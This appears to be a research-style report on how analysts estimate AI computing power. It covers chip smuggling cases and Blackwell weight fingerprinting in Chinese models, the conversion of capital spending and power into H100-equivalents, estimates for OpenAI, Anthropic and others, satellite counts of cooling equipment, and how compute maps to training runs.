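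Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia is not well placed to know, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware points out. Megaspeed could settle much of the question by showing the chips or the invoices for them. In November 2026 the Trump administration put the company on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion. The government can do this without proving in court that any chip reached China.

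Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips were diverted in this case. If all the missing chips were in a Malaysian warehouse, the total for known cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000.

Even if Megaspeed smuggled nothing, Chinese developers may have used its chips. It leases Nvidia capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to Alibaba, and Nvidia says the rules permit these leases. A perfect count of the chips inside China would not include this compute.

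### The Supermicro indictment

A stock check also depends on inspectors seeing real servers, and in the Supermicro case they allegedly did not. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

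The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1, ordered the servers and signed papers saying it would use them itself. After delivery, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025, but they give a firm figure for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

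When Supermicro's compliance staff checked on the servers in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, a security camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so that they could move them onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, and Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

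Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board-led inquiry found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme. A federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission have demanded documents from the company. An earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running at the time.

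### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

The estimates above give little information about which Chinese developer has the chips. There is some evidence about particular companies for Blackwell chips, which have always required a US licence to ship to China.

The earliest estimates came from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited six people. They said that after Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested servers in Southeast Asian data centres, dealers took the servers apart and reassembled them in China. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

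On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, The Straits Times). The official would not say how the government got this information, so outsiders could not check the claim. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips.

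On 12 November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of models whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models that four Chinese developers had released since April: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies carried traces of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

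The traces date from before training, when software fills the model with random-looking starting values. A generator calculates these values from a single number called the seed. The chip divides this work among many small workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the model, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore produces different arrangements on chips with different numbers of processing units. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

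Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive, for example in the rows reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. With that many attempts, some will match fairly well by luck, so DePue tested each match on weights left out of the search. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

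DePue also ran the process on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows DePue had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had already said which chips they used, and it was right every time, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports.

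A specially configured AMD chip can produce the same layouts. DePue ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but DePue has not named the researchers. As of mid-November, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, although DePue has published the code so that others can.

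The result is strong evidence that someone created these models' starting values on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that the developers used Blackwells to train the models, since they could have moved to other hardware after that first step, though they would have had little reason to. The study describes its evidence as supporting this conclusion "without proving" it, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

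The traces don't show where the chips were. Mahadik notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies rent computing from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may sell Blackwells. The study therefore supports the American official's claim about the type of chip, but not the claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

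DePue also estimated that the developers needed about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five largest runs together. The study presents these figures with low confidence, since they depend on guesses about how long training took and how much data the developers used. If they are roughly right, the five runs used about 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval would be more than enough for these models, so the study can't help decide whether the total is low or high.

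The method works well for released models, whose developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site. But analysts need a model's weights to use the method, so it can't identify the chips behind an undisclosed model or one that a company keeps on its own servers. Developers can also now hide the traces the method relies on by creating the model's starting values on another chip.

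### A server rack in a loan file

Two weeks after DePue's study, Bloomberg reported on Blackwell hardware at a known address in China. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged equipment as security. The bank's regulatory filings gave the serial number of one item. Reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the equipment, under a model name that matches a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The Straits Times carried the full report under the headline *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed and has ties to several companies that invested in the Shanghai site.

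Loan records are useful because the lender needs to know exactly which servers it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. A borrower who misdescribes them may lose the loan, so these records are likely to be more accurate than customs declarations, which smugglers have a strong reason to falsify. German tank factories similarly kept accurate gearbox numbers because they needed the information themselves.

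A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, had obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025 with documents that described a GB200 server, another Blackwell product. It also listed 32 servers with older H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes those servers harder to trace.

Customs data show that the same company, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and each unit cost $264,108. That is far too much for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Hopper chips. Dividing the shipment's value by the unit price gives about 42 servers, or about 330 chips if each held the usual eight.

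Tax records can reveal purchases too. Chinese invoices showed that Sharetronic, which sells and rents out AI servers, had obtained around 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.

Bloomberg could not establish how the Blackwell rack reached China. Gigabyte knows who the rack's first buyer was but declined to name them. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site. Shanghai Shuoyao says that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their cooperation is ordinary business.

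The size of a loan is a poor guide to the number of chips it covers. At about $70,000 a chip, the price DePue's study used, the 72 chips in the rack would cost about $5 million, so the $14 million loan probably covered other equipment too. The filings also omit anything the companies bought with their own money. Local media have reported that the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, but Bloomberg could not tell how many were there. The site's construction plans require a level of processing power per unit of electricity that Chinese chips could hardly reach, which suggests that the operators expected to use many more Nvidia chips than the few identified in the loan records.

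## How does capital spending translate into computing power?

The Shanghai loan records describe a few servers at a single address. Large American technology companies report far larger capital spending every quarter but rarely disclose which machines they bought. To convert this spending into computing power, analysts first estimate how much electrical capacity it pays for, then how many chips that capacity can run.

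### Where the figures come from

Most estimates start with the capital expenditure in a company's quarterly and annual accounts, but companies define it differently. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment between July and September 2026 but reported capital expenditure of $45.2 billion, mainly because it includes finance leases. These are rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, often because they cover most of the asset's useful life. Microsoft counts the full value of such a lease when it begins, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some other companies leave leases out. To compare companies, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* applies one definition to the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and finds that they spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

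An accounting change can shift reported capital spending by billions of dollars. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a building's life under the old assumption but only 48% under the new one, so it would probably become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of its capital expenditure. CFO Dive reported that the company's forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although it still planned to build the same amount. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate used below, an analyst who missed the change would conclude that Microsoft had cancelled almost 400 megawatts of computing.

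Companies also disclose some of what they have promised to pay later. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that found five cloud and technology companies had committed $1.1 trillion to data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Together with the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, they had agreed to buy $1.7 trillion worth of chips, memory, networking gear and other goods. Google's purchase commitments alone had grown from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion.

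Commitments give earlier notice of new capacity than capital expenditure does, but they are harder to convert into an estimate of chips. The period over which the companies will pay is unclear, and they could renegotiate. The $1.7 trillion may also count some hardware twice, because a cloud company can commit to buying Nvidia's chips while Nvidia commits to buying the memory that goes into them.

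Even one company's commitments are easy to misread. Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in a year, according to BTW Media. This increase does not equal the value of the new leases it signed, because some older leases began during the year and dropped out of the total.

Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital expenditure. For Google's own chips (TPUs), the best evidence comes from their supplier, Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100e. Sales figures measure hardware more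 directly than a buyer's total spending does, but the buyer may not be the company that uses the chips.

Building and air-quality permits describe the physical plans for a site and contain no totals of this kind, so they are most useful for checking an estimate that started from spending figures.

### What else the money buys

None of the big cloud companies discloses exactly how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI. Microsoft added $68 billion of physical assets, net of retirements, in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI found that IT equipment made up 57% of the increase and buildings 39%, but IT equipment includes ordinary servers that store files and run websites. Between April and June 2026, about two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mostly processors for both AI and other work. The share rose to about three-quarters between July and September.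 Part of that spending reflected higher memory and storage prices, which raise spending without adding computing power.

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* estimates AI hardware spending for whole economies by multiplying a country's spending on computer hardware by the share of its computing and communications patents that concern AI. This is a fairly weak substitute for knowing what people bought. The patent definitions compared earlier gave AI shares that differed almost sixfold, and a similar range here would change the hardware estimate just as much. A country can also buy many AI chips without patenting much.

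Spending usually comes before usable capacity. A company pays for land and construction long before it can switch anything on, and the chips then have to be assembled into servers, installed and tested. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes this takes between six weeks and six months from the sale of a chip. The cloud company CoreWeave once needed about three months to install hardware and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, many companies took months longer than planned to deploy Nvidia's new GB200 servers because the racks overheated.

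The delay between buying chips and running them matters a lot when purchases are growing quickly, because a large share of the chips a company owns will be new. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running.

Companies sometimes receive hardware before they pay for it. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025, so its cash spending for that period did not include some machines it had already received. Late deliveries also affect spending totals. Microsoft said in October 2026 that its capital expenditure for the quarter reflected delays in capacity it had expected from other companies. An analyst who looked only at the total might have thought Microsoft was slowing down.

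### Converting $10 billion into chips

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a new AI data centre. Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the peak electricity drawn by the computing equipment. Of that $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, $10 billion buys about 263 megawatts (MW) of IT power. The company would spend about $6.8 billion on equipment and $3.2 billion on everything else.

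A GB200 server draws 1,833 watts per chip, including its ordinary processors and other parts. Epoch AI adds 14% for the remaining IT equipment in the building, which brings the IT power per chip to about 2,090 watts. Dividing 263 MW by 2,090 watts gives about 126,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they provide about 319,000 H100e.

The table repeats the calculation for the H100 and for Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designed.

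| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 263 MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 126,000 | 319,000 |
| H100 | 1,453 W | 181,000 | 181,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 302,000 | 198,000 |

The company gets the most chips with Trainium2 and the most computing power with the GB200. An analyst who knows the budget exactly but guesses the wrong chip can therefore be off by a factor of almost 1.8. A GB200 is strictly a module containing two of the chips counted here, so someone who misreads an announcement of "50,000 GB200s" could also arrive at double or half the true number.

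The example also ignores price differences. It assumes a gigawatt of equipment costs $26 billion whichever chip the company buys, which implies about $54,000 for each GB200 chip and $38,000 for each H100, including a share of the networking. Epoch AI uses a single rate because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. But individual buyers can pay much less. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that an hour on Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less in total than an hour on a GB200 of similar speed. Google could therefore get many more than 319,000 H100e for its $10 billion.

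The estimate also depends on what the $10 billion covers. If the building already exists, the money equips 385 MW, enough for about 466,000 H100e with GB200s. If the $10 billion is for land and construction alone, it prepares space for 833 MW of equipment but buys no chips. A press release about a "$10 billion data centre" could mean either of these or the combined cost of building and equipment.

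### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI rents its computing from other companies, so analysts can't estimate its compute from its capital expenditure. Epoch AI has instead made two estimates of how much compute the company had at the end of 2025, one from its electrical capacity and one from its cloud bill.

The first estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosed power use, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. That 1.9 gigawatts would have powered about 1.3 million H100e if every chip had been an H100, or about 2.3 million if every chip had been a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling shortly before, which allows time for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

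Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI thinks the company was probably reporting IT power, but sees a 10% chance that the figure covers the whole facility, including cooling. In that case the total would be just over 1 million H100e.

The second estimate starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Analysts can't simply divide the 2025 figure by a price, because that would give the average amount of compute over the year, and OpenAI had much more in December than in January. They first have to estimate how fast it was spending at the end of the year. For illustration, if that rate was $20 billion a year and OpenAI paid $1.50 for the use of one H100e for an hour, it had

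$20 billion ÷ ($1.50 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.5 million H100e

Epoch AI's own version uses a range of prices and growth rates and gives 1.64 million, with a 90% interval from 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

The two results differ by only 6% although they start from different data, so it is unlikely that both are badly wrong. But the close match is partly luck, since for the end of 2024 the same methods give 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, a gap of about a third. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for a specific date, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a rate.

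### Anthropic's smaller bill

The spending and power figures are less consistent for Anthropic. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. Yet it had about 1.4 gigawatts of power at the end of the year, roughly 75% as much as OpenAI.

The figure for Anthropic's power capacity is a rival's estimate, from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI presumably wanted those investors to think it was well ahead. If that led it to understate the figure, Anthropic's real capacity was higher, and the mismatch would be larger.

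Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to have much effect on the annual bill. It also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Amazon's Trainium2 does less calculation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Anthropic would have needed more power for the same compute. Finally, the two figures may cover different things.

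Cheaper chips could plausibly account for a large part of the gap. If each company's spending grew steadily through 2025 at the rate implied by its 2024 and 2025 totals, then by December OpenAI would have been spending about $24.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $10.8 billion, still only 44% as much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e of compute at that point. Dividing spending by compute gives about $1.00 per H100e-hour for Anthropic and $1.60 for OpenAI. A discount of that size is believable, given what SemiAnalysis says about the cost of TPUs.

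There is also physical evidence that Anthropic had more compute than its spending suggests. At OpenAI's prices, 42% of the spending would have paid for about 730,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana already had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips. A second Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000 more, probably also for Anthropic. That would leave only about 60,000 H100e for the many Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rented.

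Rental prices can also change quickly. In August 2025, long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. In 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Some of the increase may reflect different contract terms, but an analyst who applied the 2025 price to this contract would estimate about three times as much compute as Google is getting.

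### Compute in someone else's accounts

When a company rents chips, the owner records them as assets and the renter records the rent as a running cost, so the chips may not appear in the renter's capital expenditure. This affects a large part of the industry, because virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

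The owner's accounts can therefore mislead as well, by overstating the computing power the owner uses itself. SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI, had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in Tennessee by mid-2026. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that this left roughly 1.1 million H100e for SpaceX's own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI. Someone who read only SpaceX's balance sheet would credit the laboratory with chips that were running Anthropic's models.

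Some chips are rented to one company, which then rents them to another. Microsoft rents capacity from other companies, and it was almost certainly the customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If CoreWeave buys a server and rents it to Microsoft, which uses it to supply OpenAI, the server's cost appears in CoreWeave's capital expenditure, Microsoft's lease payments and OpenAI's cloud bill. Adding up the three companies' spending would count the server three times.

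Suppliers' filings occasionally reveal who is renting computing power. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using compute equal to about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold.

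When an AI laboratory belongs to a large company, the parent decides how to divide its chips and seldom publishes the split. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes both chips rented to outside customers and chips running Google DeepMind's models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Google had 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind's share would be about 1.6 million.

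Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 it said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to this core business rather than generative AI. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's frontier models, gets about half of Meta's compute, but the share could be from a third to four-fifths.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025.

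| Developer | Main evidence | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power disclosures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an assumed share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and an assumed share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
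| SpaceXAI | Company statements and satellite images | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The intervals for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic overlap too much for outsiders to rank all three confidently, although Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic. The SpaceXAI estimate is the most precise because the company published chip counts for two large sites and then used nearly all the chips itself.

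### Counting fans from above

Analysts can check these figures against satellite images of a data centre's cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the data centre needs enough cooling equipment to remove it. In a modern AI data centre, most of this equipment is outside, on the roof or next to the walls.

The first step is to find the site. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies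 a similar approach to the first Colossus site and to a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

The researchers then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. They have collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

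Epoch AI calculates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The multiplier accounts for overhead, which exists because the cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by standard engineering conversions. The IT power has to be somewhat lower than this. If the facility uses 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment, the IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

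The method is usually less accurate than that. A unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of the other estimate. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of these cases, so it may be less accurate on new ones. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

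Permits help to narrow down a data centre's power capacity. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some applications also include blueprints. Companies often install enough backup to cover the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres they increasingly install much less, so the generators' total power may understate the site's capacity. Companies also change their plans. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

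Epoch AI had six sources on power at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. Their figures for total facility power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest, even though the site is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world.

The researchers made a bigger mistake at Fairwater, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. As a result, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI caught the error because that figure was far too high for a building of that size. If the same confusion had produced a figure 50% too high at a smaller site, it might well have gone unnoticed.

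Amazon's standard data centres are also hard to assess from outside because they have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had estimated 15% earlier in the year, but they counted chips instead of computing power, and Epoch AI has since added many sites. Much of the missing compute is probably in data centres below 100 MW, which are harder to find and attract less news coverage.

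Images also rarely show who is using a building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents, more than the Huawei site discussed below. The source lists the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei does not publish a list of chips for its data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, so the estimate for the site depends heavily on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power as of November 2026.

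The satellite images show how long the money was tied up before the site could run computations. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. The second followed in May 2026 and the third in August. To judge whether a building was operating, the researchers looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and a spinning blade moves in between. They also looked for parked cars and for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as operating.

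The chip count needs more assumptions. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment on four buildings, including one that is not yet running, could support 286 MW. Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). It then reduced the capacity because only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use. The 76% figure covers the whole area and might not apply to Huawei's buildings. The three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e, instead of 81,000, if all their racks were full.

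Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales and the time it takes to install hardware that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, but nobody has counted them. The 910C is about 76% as fast as an H100, and the site draws about 1,500 watts per chip, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for an H100.

As a result, comparing sites by power alone overstates Horinger's computing capacity relative to the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Horinger has 18% of that power but only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it held Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half.

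Epoch AI also lists a capital cost of $6.4 billion for the site. It multiplies 170 MW by $38 billion per gigawatt, an average it applies to every site, and doesn't use any information about what Huawei paid. The costs of Huawei's own chips and of construction in Inner Mongolia may both differ considerably from that average.

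## How well does computing power predict what a model can do?

An analyst who knows exactly how many chips a developer has still can't judge its models without estimating how much of that hardware was used to train them and how good the developer's methods were.

### Why larger training runs tend to give better models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the chips adjust the model's parameters slightly to make the next batch better. A model with more parameters can capture subtler patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both take compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations for each parameter and each token:

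training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

As compute grows, a model's predictions improve fairly smoothly, but each further improvement takes several times more compute than the last, so developers think in multiples. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. On that scale, a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two is off by only about 15% of a generation.

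However, outsiders want to know whether a model can break into a computer network or design a drug, and no formula can work that out from FLOP. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has run into this problem. Its model of AI progress uses "effective compute", or compute adjusted for improvements in method, so the group has to decide how much of it a fully automated programmer would need. It first relied on the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other measures, which are how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue the companies earn.

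### From 319,000 chips to a training run

The $10 billion data centre in the previous section had about 319,000 H100e. On paper, one H100e performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose they reach 35% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the whole fleet could perform

319,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

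A developer would rarely give all its chips to one training run. A run that gets 5% of the chips uses about 10²⁶ FLOP, and one that gets 60% uses about 1.1 × 10²⁷. The higher figure is 12 times the lower one, even though the example assumes the analyst knows the exact number of chips. A factor of 12 equals about half a generation of GPT by OpenAI's historical pattern.

The other assumptions can shift the whole range. A run of 200 days would double it, and training with 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does half as fast, would halve it.

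The calculation is more useful for ruling out training runs that are too large for the chips. Even at their full rated speed, these chips could perform only 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. A developer that completed a run of 10²⁸ operations in that time must have had more chips or used even less precise arithmetic.

### How developers divide their compute

The final training runs behind released models take up a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to those runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and similar work.

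The estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's total bill with Epoch AI's estimates of what it cost to train the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. The training estimates cover only the runs that produced those models. If OpenAI had also trained a large model without releasing it, the cost would be part of the other $4.5 billion.

If a tenth of a year's compute went into a single 100-day run, that run would use about 37% of the research chips for those 100 days. OpenAI's $500 million covered several models, so each run's share was probably smaller.

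Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Free access to Claude took up to $640 million, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, those uses received at least $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion. An analyst who knew the total bill and assumed a constant split would therefore have underestimated the growth in this spending by about a fifth.

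Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

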